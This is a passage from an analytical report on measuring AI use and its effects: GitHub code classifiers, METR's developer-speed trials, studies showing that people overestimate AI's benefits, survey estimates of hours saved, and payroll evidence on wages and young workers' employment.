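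There is good evidence that the classifier detects AI use. The corrected share for the US was about zero in 2020 and rose sharply after the releases of GitHub Copilot, ChatGPT and GPT-4. Gradual changes in human style would not produce jumps at those times.

By the end of 2024, AI wrote an estimated 29 percent of Python functions by US developers. heise online's *AI in software dev* lists the published figures for the other countries: 24 percent in France, 23 in Germany, 20 in India, 15 in Russia and 12 in China. The newest GitHub users relied on AI for 37 percent of their code and the most experienced for 27 percent. Men and women did not differ in their AI use, although the researchers guessed gender from first names.

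Daniotti et al. also compared each developer's output at different levels of AI use. Going from no AI use to 29 percent was associated with 3.6 percent more commits per quarter. Senior developers accounted for the whole increase, with 6.2 percent more commits, while early-career developers showed no significant gain. This doesn't prove that AI use caused the increase, because a developer who starts an exciting project may both commit more and use more AI. The estimated gain also changed between versions of the paper. The 2025 version put it at 2.4 percent, with nearly the same estimate of AI use.

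All of this concerns public Python projects. Code inside companies might look different, and so might code written since coding agents became common.

### Why signed commits are a minimum

Some coding agents, such as Claude Code, can add a line to a commit that credits the agent as co-author. Anyone can search public code for these lines without a classifier and with very few false positives. But the count is a poor estimate of how much code AI writes. Developers can turn the line off or delete it, autocomplete tools don't usually add one, and code copied from a chat window doesn't come with one. The search also misses private repositories.

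The trend in signatures can also mislead. Suppose AI helps with 40 percent of commits in two successive years, but the share of those that carry a signature rises from 10 to 50 percent as developers move from chatbots to agents. Signed commits would rise fivefold, from 4 to 20 percent of all commits, even though AI helped with the same share of commits in both years. A signature also doesn't show how much of the commit the agent wrote.

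### Where the traces agree with surveys and with each other

| Trace | Level | Ranking | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payments | Far too high for US firms in general | Industries in a plausible order | Direction clear, pace affected by new customers and late data |
| Text | Plausible for biomedical papers up to 2025 | Countries differ partly in their need for help with English | Good at first, weaker each year |
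| Code | Plausible for public Python, if the error rates hold | Clear by experience, doubtful for China | Jumps match product releases |

Payments, code and published text all show, as surveys do, that AI use has grown a great deal since 2022. This agreement strengthens the evidence because the sources have different weaknesses. Embarrassment about using AI can change survey answers but not payment records, and a change in the Census Bureau's question wording can't affect how often "delves" appears in abstracts. AI companies' revenue has also grown. *Introducing the Stripe AI Index* (Tedeschi, 2026) tracked nearly 20,000 AI businesses that take payments through Stripe and found that their combined revenue rose 103 percent in a year. The median business grew by only 41 percent, so the combined figure reflects growth at large sellers more than the number of customers using AI.

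Payments and surveys also broadly agree on which industries use AI most. The information industry leads in Ramp's data, JPMorganChase's data and the Census survey, and finance comes second in Ramp's. But the payment sources differ on how many firms pay for AI. In September 2026, 43 percent of construction firms on Ramp did, while only 9 percent of small construction firms that bank with JPMorganChase had ever done so by the end of 2025.

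Text and code give opposite rankings of the US and China. In 2025, an estimated 82 percent of biomedical papers from China showed signs of AI writing, compared with 39 percent from the US. In a study of code on GitHub, the US ranked first of six countries for AI use at the end of 2024, and China ranked last. Chinese researchers have more reason than American ones to want help with their English, but Python code doesn't require polished English. Chinese programmers also face blocks on American AI services, and many share their code on Gitee, a Chinese site that the study didn't cover.

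## Can people tell how much AI improves their work?

People usually overestimate how much AI improves their work, at least in the few experiments that have tested this. Payments, code and published text can show that people use AI but not what they gain from it, so researchers often ask the users. Even an honest user may struggle to answer, because to say how much time AI saved on a report, she has to estimate how long the same report would have taken without it.

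### Do people know how good their AI-assisted work is?

In *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2025) gave 246 people 20 logic problems from the US Law School Admission Test. Participants had ChatGPT open next to each problem and had to send it at least one message before answering. They got 13.0 right on average. In an earlier study, people who did the same problems without AI averaged 9.5, so ChatGPT seems to have added about 3.5 points. But the participants who used ChatGPT thought they had got 16.5 right on average.

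They also guessed that they would have got 11.6 right without AI, so they believed ChatGPT had added 4.9 points, about 1.4 times the apparent gain. The error in the gain is smaller than the error in the score because they overestimated both scores, and much of the overestimate cancels out when one is subtracted from the other.

For a second experiment, Fernandes and colleagues recruited their own comparison group and promised a bonus for accurate estimates.

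| | Average score | Average estimate | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| With ChatGPT (245 people) | 13.3 | 17.1 | 3.8 |
| Without AI (207 people) | 9.7 | 13.6 | 3.9 |
| Difference between the groups | 3.6 | 3.5 | |

Both groups overestimated their scores by nearly 4 points, so AI doesn't seem to have caused the overconfidence. Because the two errors were so similar, the difference between the groups' estimates was still 3.5 points, almost exactly ChatGPT's measured benefit of 3.6 (last row).

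Employers could use the same method by giving AI to a random half of their staff and asking everyone how well they did, without asking anyone to imagine working differently. This would fail if AI changed how overconfident people are. The first experiment suggests that it might, since AI users overestimated themselves more than the people in the earlier study did. But the second experiment is the fairer comparison, because both groups had the same instructions and bonus.

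The estimates were less useful for ranking individuals. Among AI users, estimated and actual scores correlated at 0.32 in the first experiment and 0.34 in the second. Someone whose estimate was in the top half would therefore have about a 60 percent chance of scoring in the top half, compared with 52 percent for someone in the top half on self-rated AI literacy. People were also poor at telling which of their answers were wrong. If an AI user had one right answer and one wrong one, they would have been more confident in the right one only about 62 percent of the time.

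People who rated their technical knowledge of AI more highly overestimated their scores more (correlations of 0.21 and 0.20). *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, a news item from the Finnish research institute HIIT, quotes one of the researchers as saying that higher AI literacy brings more overconfidence. I doubt that the data show this. Participants rated their own AI literacy, and such ratings barely correlate with test scores. People who overrate their knowledge probably overrate their scores too, so the link may reflect optimism more than knowledge.

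Unlike the studies of AI literacy, these experiments also provide evidence on the Dunning–Kruger effect. Fernandes and colleagues fitted a model that separates a general tendency to overestimate from any extra difficulty that weak performers have in judging themselves. They found both when people worked without AI, but clear evidence only of the general tendency when people used it. A plausible reason is that many participants passed on ChatGPT's answers. HIIT reports that most people rarely sent more than one message per question. ChatGPT alone averaged 13.7, slightly more than the people using it, but participants in the first experiment thought it would have scored 17.7.

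### The programmers who thought they were faster

Time is easier to measure than quality, but people misjudge it too. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial that METR ran in early 2025 with 16 experienced programmers. They worked on large open-source projects that they had contributed to for five years on average. They listed real tasks, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. METR then allowed or banned AI on each task, essentially by coin flip.

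The programmers completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average, and recorded how long they spent on each. When they were allowed to use AI, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models.

Before starting, the programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent. Afterwards, they estimated that it had cut it by 20 percent. According to their time records, AI had increased it by 19 percent. A task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI therefore took about 119 minutes with it, but the programmers believed it had taken about 80. Outside experts did no better, although the researchers paid them for accuracy. Economists predicted a 39 percent cut and machine learning specialists a 38 percent cut.

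The measured times were also self-reports, because the programmers logged their own hours. But they only had to remember how long they had worked, whereas estimating the time AI saved meant guessing how long the same work would have taken without it. They also believed that AI was helping, so they had no obvious reason to exaggerate the hours they spent using it. The trial is therefore a good reason to ask people how long a task took instead of how much time AI saved.

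The slowdown is outdated, because newer models have long since replaced the ones in the trial. Even then, the result applied to experts working on code they knew very well. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* summarises other trials, in which developers finished tasks 21 to 56 percent faster with AI. One of the largest speedups came from a simple exercise in building a web server.

METR (2025) pointed out that the evidence is stronger for the gap between the programmers' beliefs and their measured speed than for the slowdown itself. The confidence interval for the slowdown ran from 2 to 39 percent. If the true figure was only 2 percent, AI made almost no difference to the programmers' speed, but their belief that it saved 20 percent of their time was still wrong by 22 percentage points.

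### Why METR could not simply repeat the trial

METR (2026) started a larger trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, including ten from its first trial, who worked on more than 800 tasks across 143 projects. The returning developers took an estimated 18 percent less time with AI, with an interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more. The new developers took an estimated 4 percent less, with an interval from 15 percent less to 9 percent more. METR considers these figures very weak evidence of how much AI helped and thinks they are likely underestimates.

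The main problem was that many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to join because they would have had to do half their tasks by hand. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which made refusing easier. Among those who did join, 30 to 50 percent said they had held back some tasks in case the coin flip meant doing them without AI. One said they avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 by hand.

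Holding back a single job like that can hide most of the benefit. Suppose a developer has nine tasks that each take two hours by hand and one that takes 20. AI shortens each small task by 5 percent and cuts the large one to two hours, so her total time falls from 38 hours to about 19. If she submits only the nine small tasks to the trial, the measured saving will be 5 percent instead of about 50 percent.

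Developers chose which tasks to withhold according to how much they *thought* AI would help, and the first trial showed that such beliefs can be wrong. The missing tasks would bias the result only if these beliefs were related to the real savings. A reanalysis of METR's public data suggests that they were, at least somewhat. In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, the blogger TFD (2026) estimated a 12 percent saving on tasks where developers had forecast that AI would save at least an hour, and 5 percent on the rest. But TFD chose the one-hour cutoff partly because it made the difference larger, and gave no margins of error.

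TFD also makes a rough correction, estimating that the overall saving would rise from 6 to about 20 percent if half the tasks and developers were missing from the data and AI helped the missing ones about as much as it helped the best cases in the data. TFD acknowledges that this is a guess about data nobody has. I think METR is right about the direction of the error, but neither analysis can show its size.

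AI agents also made time harder to measure. Some developers started an agent on one task and worked on another while they waited, so they struggled to say how long either had taken. Future trials will probably have to measure how much people finish in a week instead of how long each task takes.

### Do people make the same mistake on small tasks?

More recent experiments help explain how people misjudge the time AI saves. In *The efficiency-gain illusion*, Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) used tasks that take less than five minutes, such as adding 27 and 56 or naming an Olympic medallist. One group predicted how long the tasks would take, and another did them, either alone or with a chatbot.

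People predicted quite accurately how long the tasks would take without AI, guessing 99 seconds when the actual time was 94. But they predicted 43 seconds with AI, and the tasks took 86. They therefore expected AI to save 56 seconds, but it saved only 7.5, a difference that could have been due to chance. On the easier versions of the tasks, AI users were 10 seconds slower. People seem to have forgotten to count the time needed to use the chatbot. They spent about 49 seconds on the prompt and 38 on dealing with the answer, even though many simply pasted in the instructions.

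Practice did not correct the mistake. After two tasks with AI, people were less inclined to think that easy tasks were quicker by hand. They chose AI for 45 percent of later tasks, compared with 28 percent among people who had started without it. A companion experiment in *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) also found that frequent AI users misjudged the time savings as much as other people did.

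In the companion experiment, tasks took about as long with AI but felt easier, so people may mistake ease for speed. Evidence from the workplace is less clear. In *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026), a case study of one company's engineers, the hours that engineers said AI agents saved them were almost unrelated to how mentally demanding they found working with the agents (a correlation of 0.11). Almost a third said that agents made their work more demanding, and one wrote, "I do more, but my brain gets much more tired." If people judged speed mainly by effort, reported time savings and mental demand should have been more closely related.

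The results for small tasks shouldn't be applied directly to professional work, because a minute spent writing a prompt cancels the benefit on a one-minute task but hardly matters on a task that takes all day. The people who made the predictions were also not the ones who did the tasks, so the experiments compare averages and can't show how wrong any one person was.

*Does AI Save Time on Product Design?* (Stewart, Anise and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial by the design software company Figma that came close to measuring the error in a professional setting. Fifty designers and 50 product managers were given three tasks, and half of each group could use Figma's AI tool. Moderators timed everyone. Among people who finished, those with the tool took about 20 percent less time, but the saving came mostly from product managers, and designers showed no clear overall saving. Figma sells the tool,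 but an outside firm ran the sessions, and the unflattering result for designers makes the study more credible.

The participants also rated how easy the tasks were, and those with AI gave ratings 16 percent higher. An ease rating can't be compared with a time saving. If the researchers had asked the AI users how long the tasks would have taken without AI, they could have compared the average answer with the other group's actual times.

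### Faster work and more valuable work

Even an accurate report of how much faster AI makes someone can overstate how much more valuable their work has become. METR gives the example of an academic who spends 4 hours of a 40-hour week using AI to build a small website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. Without AI, her week's work would have taken 36 + 120 = 156 hours, so she can truthfully say that AI made her 3.9 times as fast. But she would never have built the site without AI. If it is worth as much to her as six hours of her usual work, her week produced the value of 42 usual hours instead of 40, a gain of 5 percent.

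METR (2026) uses the term "Cadillac tasks" for tasks that people do only because AI has made them quicker. It uses a simpler example to show how the choice of tasks affects uplift. An engineer spends four hours of the day writing documents and four changing code. Each document takes an hour. Each code change takes an hour by hand and half an hour with AI.

| Tasks in the comparison | Time by hand | Time with AI | Uplift |
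|---|---|---|---|
| Her old day: 4 documents, 4 code changes | 8 hours | 6 hours | 1.33x |
| Her new day: 4 documents, 8 code changes | 12 hours | 8 hours | 1.5x |

The increase in the value of her work should lie between these figures. The lower figure leaves out the benefit of doing more of the work that AI has sped up. The higher one counts the four extra code changes as worth the four hours they would have taken by hand, though she didn't think they were worth that much time before. If the value of a day's work is the square root of documents times code changes, it rises by a factor of 1.41.

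The choice of tasks used to measure uplift matters more as AI improves. If a code change takes five hours by hand and one hour with AI, uplift is 1.7x on the tasks an engineer did before AI, 3x on the tasks they do with it, and 2.2x in the value of their work. An honest engineer could give any of these answers to a survey that asks "how much faster are you?" without specifying the tasks.

METR's ordering assumes that people know how much AI helps with each task and choose their work accordingly, but the programmers in the first trial did not know. Someone who spends her day on tasks where AI only seems to help may produce less value than before.

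Surveys provide some evidence that the time people report saving with AI is a poor measure of the value it adds. In *The AI Era's Lines of Code?*, engineers who said that some of their agents' output was not valuable reported the same median time saving as those who didn't. *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026) reports a correlation of only 0.008 between the time workers said they had saved and the change in their output. Some may have used the time to do better work or take longer breaks, neither of which would show up as more output.

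### What technical workers say about their gains

Between February and April 2026, METR asked 349 programmers, researchers, academics, founders and other technical workers how much AI increased the speed and value of their work. The median answer was 3x for speed and between 1.4x and 2x for value, depending on which of three wordings the value question used. One wording asked how long it would have taken to deliver equally valuable work without AI.

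METR expected a gap between speed and value if people do many Cadillac tasks, but was surprised that the gap wasn't larger. Someone who would have needed two months to match the value of last month's work should also say that she would have produced half that value in one month. Answers to those two questions differed noticeably, which suggests that many people found it hard to put a number on value.

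The median respondent to METR's survey recalled a 1.3x uplift in value for March 2025, reported 2x for March 2026 and expected 2.5x for March 2027. The programmers in the first trial had forecast that AI would save them 24 percent of their time in early 2025, also an uplift of about 1.3x, but their time records implied 0.84x. The match between the recalled and forecast uplifts is a reason to suspect that people remember what they believed about AI rather than its actual effect, although the two groups were different people and one estimated value while the other estimated speed.

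METR's own employees reported the smallest gains in value of any group. METR tentatively suggests that they lowered their estimates because they knew about the first trial. They may instead have lowered them too far, or AI may help less with their work. Knowing about a bias seems to change people's answers, so surveys before and after a well-publicised study may not be comparable.

METR looked more closely at seven people who had claimed gains in value of 10x or more on at least two questions. It could see public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. It was suspicious of two others because their descriptions didn't match what it thought agents could do. One person did seem to have agents doing an impressive amount of work, but METR thought this reflected greater speed or output more than greater value. The remaining two had given too little detail to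 judge. These were METR's impressions of extreme cases, so they are weak evidence about people who answered 2x.

Only about 2 percent of the people METR emailed responded. Heavier AI users reported larger gains, so if they were also more likely to respond, the medians are too high.

Some people report that AI saves them little time. *Beyond the Commit* (2026) surveyed 2,898 engineers about GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant. Although 86 percent were satisfied with it, about 60 percent said it saved them less than an hour a week. The correlation between satisfaction and time saved was 0.34. People can evidently like a tool without saying it saves them much time, so a satisfaction score is a poor substitute for a question about time.

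### Can work records replace people's estimates?

Using records of finished work avoids asking people to imagine working without AI, but it still requires an estimate of how long the work would have taken by hand. METR collected 5,305 transcripts of Claude Code sessions from seven of its technical staff in January 2026. It had an AI model estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed to produce the successful parts without AI, then divided this estimate by the time the staff member had spent.

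The results ranged from about 1.5x to 13x, depending on the person. METR treats them as a soft upper bound on uplift, for several reasons. Staff used Claude Code where they expected it to help, so the transcripts leave out the rest of their work. If someone is four times as fast for half the day and no faster in meetings for the other half, her overall uplift is only 2.5x. METR's staff are also specialists, who would have done many of these tasks faster than a typical experienced engineer. And some of the tasks were Cadillac tasks, which people would not have done without AI. In a small sample of one person's code changes, such tasks made up about 47 percent of the estimated time the changes would have taken by hand.

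Both halves of the calculation are imprecise. METR had only 34 human estimates to compare with the model's. The model's estimates were typically within a factor of two or three of the human ones, and usually longer. To measure the time spent with AI, METR counted every ten-minute period in which the person typed at least one message. This misses periods spent only reading the agent's code, and counts a full ten minutes even if the person typed only one five-second message.

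METR also asked several of the staff how much faster Claude Code had made them that day, and all of their estimates were lower than the transcript figures. So self-reports can be the more conservative measure, at least among people who study this problem professionally.

Epoch AI adapted the method to the public code of OpenAI's Codex agent. It asked three AI models how long each of 7,524 merged code changes would have taken an experienced engineer by hand, used the middle estimate, and added up the hours for each of 41 core contributors by day. The share of their working days with more than 24 hours of estimated work rose from 2 percent in the second quarter of 2025 to 8 percent a year later.

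The 2 percent is only about two days out of 101, so it is an unreliable baseline. But the share was around 1 percent in the second half of 2025, on much more data, before rising to 5 percent in early 2026, so the increase is unlikely to be chance. It could partly reflect longer working days or wordier code. Epoch AI doesn't know how many hours anyone worked, and an AI agent may write 200 lines where a person would write 50.

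The three models' estimates agreed closely on which changes were bigger jobs, with correlations of 0.95 to 0.98, but much less on how long the jobs would take. For the median change, the highest estimate was 2.5 times the lowest. This makes the 8 percent figure less reliable than the rise, because the number of days that pass the 24-hour mark depends on how high the estimates are. The ranking could also be wrong despite the close agreement, since the models' estimates may share errors about what programmers find hard.

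Like METR, Epoch AI calls its figures an upper bound on the time saved, because without AI the engineers would have built less or built something different. Simpler records, such as usage logs, have the same limitation. In *Evolving with AI* (2026), 82 percent of the developers surveyed said that AI tools had made them more productive, and usage logs showed that AI users typed more code over time. The logs don't show whether those users saved time or produced anything more useful.

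### How large is the error?

Most of the evidence suggests that people overestimate the benefits of AI. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund, 2026) reviewed research on AI coding assistants and found that results based on opinion were largely positive, while objective measurements included many more neutral and negative results. Another review, *Vibe Coding* (2026), found a gap of about 70 percentage points between the highest productivity claims, which came from developers and vendors, and the lowest independent measurements.

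The 70-point gap between the claims and the measurements is not the size of the error, because the two come from different people using different tools on different tasks. Many of the surveys are also newer than the experiments, so improvements in AI may explain some of the gap. Measuring the error directly requires estimates and measurements of the same quantity from the same people. When METR published its 2026 survey, it knew of only one study that had both, its own first trial. The later experiments described above don't meet this requirement, since Yu and colleagues timed different people from those who gave estimates, and Stewart and colleagues asked about ease rather than the quantity they measured.

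One trial of 16 programmers is not enough to correct the results of other surveys, such as the 3x speed gain in METR's survey. A person who reports 3x believes that a job taking 100 minutes by hand takes her 33 with AI. The programmers in the trial underestimated their time with AI by about 39 minutes per 100 minutes of work by hand. Adding 39 minutes to her 33 gives 72, or a speed gain of 1.4x. But the programmers' tasks also took about 1.5 times as long as they believed, and multiplying 33 by 1.5 gives 50 minutes, or 2x. Both corrections fit the trial equally well, and either could be wrong for someone who runs several agents at once.

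METR suggests asking managers or productivity researchers instead of the workers. Managers and researchers may be less attached to the tools, but they also have to imagine how a team would perform without AI. In the first trial, the economists and machine learning experts knew the details of the study but still made larger errors than the programmers in estimating AI's effect.

Nobody has measured whether the error in these self-reports is growing or shrinking, so part of the reported rise from 1.3x to 2x could be growing optimism. METR wants to survey the same people again and compare their forecasts with their later reports. That would show whether their answers are consistent, but checking whether they are accurate would require another experiment that times people's work.

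## What can these data say about jobs and productivity?

Survey answers imply that generative AI saves US workers about 2 percent of their hours, but the true figure could easily be half that, and the saving is too small to detect in official productivity statistics. Danish records show no large effect on the pay or hours of workers who use AI. US payroll records show a relative decline in employment among young people in occupations exposed to AI, though economists disagree about how much of the decline AI has caused.

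### From a survey answer to 2 percent of all hours

The Real-Time Population Survey (RPS) asks people who used generative AI for their job in the previous week how many additional hours they would have needed to do the same work without it. According to the St. Louis Fed's *The Impact of Generative AI on Work Productivity* (2025), users in November 2024 reported saving an average of 5.4 percent of their work hours, or 2.2 hours in a 40-hour week.

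A single multiplication turns this into a figure for the whole economy, as long as users work about as many hours as everyone else:

share of all hours saved = share of workers who use AI × share of their hours that they save

In November 2025, 41 percent of workers used generative AI for their job. If they saved 5 percent of their hours, AI saved 0.41 × 0.05, or about 2 percent, of all work hours. An error in either number changes the result by the same proportion. For example, if these workers reported twice the time they actually saved, AI saved about 1 percent of all work hours. If AI had slowed them down, as it did the programmers in METR's first trial, the true figure would be negative.

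Bick, Blandin and Deming, the economists behind the survey, publish a quarterly estimate of the share of all work hours saved by generative AI. In their series, *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*, that share rose from 1.41 percent in late 2024 to 2.17 percent in the second quarter of 2026, with non-users counted as saving nothing.

Nearly all of that growth comes from new users. In the second quarter of 2026, 39.2 percent of workers had used generative AI for their job in the past week, according to the FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*, which presents data from the St. Louis Fed. Dividing 2.17 by 39.2 gives savings of about 5.5 percent of users' hours, barely more than the 5.4 percent in November 2024. This is surprising because AI models improved greatly in between.

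The answer options may explain part of it. Respondents choose from brackets, and the highest is "more than 4 additional hours". A programmer whose weekly saving grew from 5 hours to 15 would have ticked the same box both times. A fifth of users already reported saving four hours or more in 2024, so the series could miss most of the growth among the people who save the most time.

The lowest bracket is "less than 1 additional hour", so respondents can't say that AI made their work take longer. A similar Census Bureau question does allow that answer. *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026) reports that in March 2026, 10 percent of the previous week's users said AI had saved them no time, and 3 percent said it had made their work take longer. A quarter reported saving less than an hour, 31 percent one to two hours, 15 percent three to four, and 15 percent more than four.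 Counting each bracket at its midpoint and the top one as six hours gives an average of about two hours a week, close to the RPS figure.

The two surveys also give similar estimates of how many people use AI in a given week. In the Census Bureau's survey, 55 percent of workers had used AI for at least one of 11 tasks, and 70 percent of those had used it in the past week, or 38.5 percent of all workers. So the share of workers using AI, the first number in the multiplication, looks fairly reliable. The agreement on hours saved is less reassuring, because both surveys ask people to imagine a week without AI, and people who misjudge this in one survey will probably do so in the other.

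Workers say they save time on only some of the tasks they use AI for. Epoch AI's *One in five workers delegate work to AI* reports a July 2026 survey of 1,106 employed US adults. Respondents said they saved time on 37 percent of tasks where AI did part of the work and 53 percent of tasks where it did most or all of the work.

### Why saved hours may not become output

Suppose the claims handler's weekly work used to take 40 hours and AI cuts it to 38. If she goes home two hours early, or spends the two hours on more claims, her output per hour rises by about 5 percent. If she spends them reading the news at her desk, her employer records the same output and the same 40 hours, so her measured productivity doesn't change. The St. Louis Fed raises this possibility for workers whose employers don't know how much faster they have become. Extra claims also add nothing if they wait a week for a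 manager's signature.

The 2025 estimate describes a potential gain. The St. Louis Fed put the hours, wages and time savings from its survey into a standard model of production, and estimated that saving 1.4 percent of all work hours would raise productivity by 1.1 percent.

The same economists have since set out a more detailed method in a St. Louis Fed study of which tasks workers use AI for. For each task, they multiply its share of all work, the share of people doing it who use AI, and the productivity gain for those users, then add up the results. If writing reports makes up 10 percent of all work, half of the people who write them use AI, and those people become 20 percent more productive at it, the contribution is 0.10 × 0.50 × 0.20, or 1 percent. The RPS supplies estimates of the first two numbers. The third has to come from experiments, which cover few tasks, or from workers' estimates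 of time saved, which raise the original problem again.

In its November 2026 release, *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that output per hour in nonfarm businesses was 2.1 percent higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. This figure is close to the survey estimate of 2.17 percent of hours saved only by coincidence, so it doesn't confirm that estimate. The 2.17 percent is the total saving compared with a world without generative AI, which built up over more than three years, whereas the 2.1 percent is one year's growth.

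Productivity growth should be compared with the change in hours saved. Bick and colleagues put the saving at 1.81 percent in the second quarter of 2025, and it had grown by 0.36 points by the second quarter of 2026, the latest available. Even if every saved hour became output, AI would account for about a sixth of a year's productivity growth, or a twelfth if workers report twice the time they actually save. Productivity growth often moves by more than that for unrelated reasons, so the official figure is compatible with an AI contribution equal to the survey estimate, half of it, or zero.

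Industry data are a little more informative. The Kansas City Fed finds that productivity has grown faster in industries that use AI more. But a small set of industries accounts for most of the recent pickup, and AI adoption explains little of it. Staff estimates in the St. Louis Fed's *How Should the Promise of Higher Productivity Growth Change the Reality of Monetary Policy Today?* give only a 25 percent probability that the US was in a period of fast productivity growth in early 2026.

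### How wrong answers shrink the effect of AI

To find out what AI does to pay or employment, economists often compare people who say they use AI with people who say they don't. If some of them answer wrongly, each group contains members of the other, and the difference between the groups shrinks:

measured gap = true gap × (share of true users among those who say yes − share of true users among those who say no)

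In the example workforce from the section on whether people report their AI use accurately, 40 percent of workers use AI, and 85 percent of users and 5 percent of non-users say they do. Of every 100 workers, 37 say they use AI, and 34 of these (92 percent) are users. Of the 63 who say they don't, six (about 10 percent) are users. The share of users is therefore 82 percentage points higher in the first group than in the second. If AI raised its users' pay by $100 a week, the survey would show a pay gap of $82 between the two groups.

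That error is tolerable, but it gets much worse when few workers use AI. If only 5 percent do and the error rates stay the same, more than half of those who say they use AI don't, and the factor falls to 0.46. A study from the early months of ChatGPT, or of an occupation where hardly anyone uses AI, could miss half of a real effect.

Changing attitudes can also create a false trend. Suppose that 40 percent of workers use AI throughout and that its true effect on pay stays at $100 a week. Under a ban, 60 percent of users and 2 percent of non-users say they use it, and the estimated effect is 0.74 times the true one, or $74. Once nobody minds, those shares are 95 and 5 percent, the factor is 0.89, and the estimate rises to $89.

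The formula assumes that wrong answers are unrelated to pay. If they are related, they can exaggerate AI's estimated effect or make one appear where none exists. Suppose AI has no effect and everyone in the first example earns $1,000 a week, except the three non-users in every 100 who falsely say yes. Those three are ambitious managers who earn $1,200. The people who say yes then earn $16 a week more on average than those who say no.

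Dividing by a misreported adoption rate can also exaggerate AI's effect per user. Suppose a firm introduces AI, true use rises from zero to 40 percent of staff, and output rises by 2 percent. The gain per user is 5 percent. A survey with the error rates above would show use rising from 5 to 37 percent, or 32 points, and dividing 2 percent by 0.32 gives 6.25 percent per user. In the Middlebury experiment, students reported only about 92 percent of the rise in use, so calculating AI's effect per user from their answers would overstate it by 8 percent.

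### What Danish pay records show

The best attempt to combine survey answers with official records comes from Denmark. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, Humlum and Vestergaard linked two surveys, from late 2023 and 2024, to administrative records of the respondents' earnings and hours. The surveys covered 25,000 workers and 7,000 workplaces in 11 occupations exposed to AI.

AI users may have earned more than other people long before chatbots existed, so simply comparing the two groups' pay would be misleading. Humlum and Vestergaard use difference-in-differences, which compares how much each group's pay changed. If both groups' pay grew by 6 percent after ChatGPT came out, the estimated effect is zero, however large the initial gap.

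Humlum and Vestergaard's newest version, *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (2026), finds that most employers in these occupations have chatbot initiatives and that workers report productivity benefits. But earnings and recorded hours hardly changed. Two years after the launch of ChatGPT, they can rule out effects larger than 2 percent, both for workers and for whole workplaces. Correcting for misreported use with the factor of 0.82 from the example above would raise that limit only to about 2.4 percent.

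The content of jobs changed as employers created tasks such as overseeing AI and integrating it into the business. Some people who adopted chatbots moved into better-paid occupations where chatbots were more useful, but too few to affect average earnings.

According to *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, the result also holds for intensive users, for early-career jobs, and for workers who reported large gains from AI. Workers in this last group may have overestimated their gains, as people in experiments often do, or they may have produced more without getting a raise or going home earlier. Pay and hours records can't distinguish these cases because they don't measure output.

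A serious problem with surveys is that people who are optimistic about AI may overstate both their use of it and their gains from it. Linking surveys to official records fixes this, because the Danish records of pay and hours don't depend on respondents' optimism or memory. The records also go back to before respondents had heard of ChatGPT, and they cover people who didn't answer the survey, so researchers can check how respondents differ from everyone else.

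Even after linking, the answers about AI use are still self-reports. Linking also can't reveal effects that users and non-users share. If chatbots held down the pay of all Danish copywriters equally, comparing users with non-users would miss the effect. The 2 percent limit is for the end of 2024, before AI agents became common, so it is weak evidence about the effects of the systems people use now.

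### Are young workers losing jobs to AI?

Researchers can use employment records to compare occupations by their exposure to AI without knowing which workers use it. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) used payroll data on millions of US workers from ADP, a company that runs payrolls for other firms. In their August 2026 revision, which covers the period up to June, they find no widespread loss of jobs. But employment of people aged 22 to 25 in occupations highly exposed to AI is 19 percent below where it would be if it had kept pace with employment of people the same age in less exposed occupations. This gap was 15 percent in July 2025. They find no comparable gap among experienced workers.

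The 19 percent is the relative gap in these young people's employment growth between more and less exposed occupations, not the share of their jobs that has disappeared. Since November 2022, their employment has fallen by about 11 percent in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grown by about 10 percent in the other three, and 0.89 divided by 1.10 is 0.81. Growth in jobs that AI can't easily do therefore accounts for almost half of the gap. Employers seem to have hired fewer young people instead of dismissing them, and base pay has changed less than employment.

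Brynjolfsson and colleagues sort the occupations using scores of what AI could do in theory and evidence from Claude's usage logs on whether people use it to automate tasks or to help with them. The employment losses are concentrated in occupations where people mostly use it to automate tasks. The St. Louis Fed economists object that log-based scores like these are likely inaccurate, because the text of a chat often doesn't reveal the user's occupation.

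Theoretical scores also predict who uses AI unevenly. When the St. Louis Fed economists compared the best-known set of scores with their own survey, the scores explained between 5 and 50 percent of the differences in use between occupations, depending on how capable AI was assumed to be. The scores implied that 54 percent of receptionists would use AI, but 8 percent did. For customer service representatives, the figures were 61 and 30 percent. Some of the largest mismatches are probably due to chance, since the comparison included occupations with as few as 20 respondents.

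However, low use among receptionists doesn't prove that AI hasn't affected their jobs. If a company replaces half of its receptionists with an automated phone system, those who remain may truthfully say that they don't use AI, and a survey of workers won't reach the people the company would otherwise have hired. For studying automation, a theoretical score may be more useful than a survey of use, even though it predicts use poorly.

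Random errors in the scores would tend to shrink the gap between exposed and less exposed jobs, so they can't easily explain it. The greater danger is that the gap comes from something else the exposed jobs have in common. Most are desk jobs, which differ from other jobs in how much education they require, how easily people can do them from home, and how they responded to rising interest rates.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested several of these explanations. The gap persists when they leave out technology firms and computer occupations, when they account for interest rates and remote work, and when they use other exposure scores. It has also kept widening since interest rates peaked. But it shrinks when they account for education, and some of the divergence began before generative AI was widely used. The gap is also larger in ADP's data than in national surveys, which suggests that ADP's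 customers aren't typical employers. Estimates that account for each firm's overall hiring still show a gap in the same direction, but they now depend more on the details of the method. The researchers call their results descriptive and say they can't establish how much of the gap AI caused.

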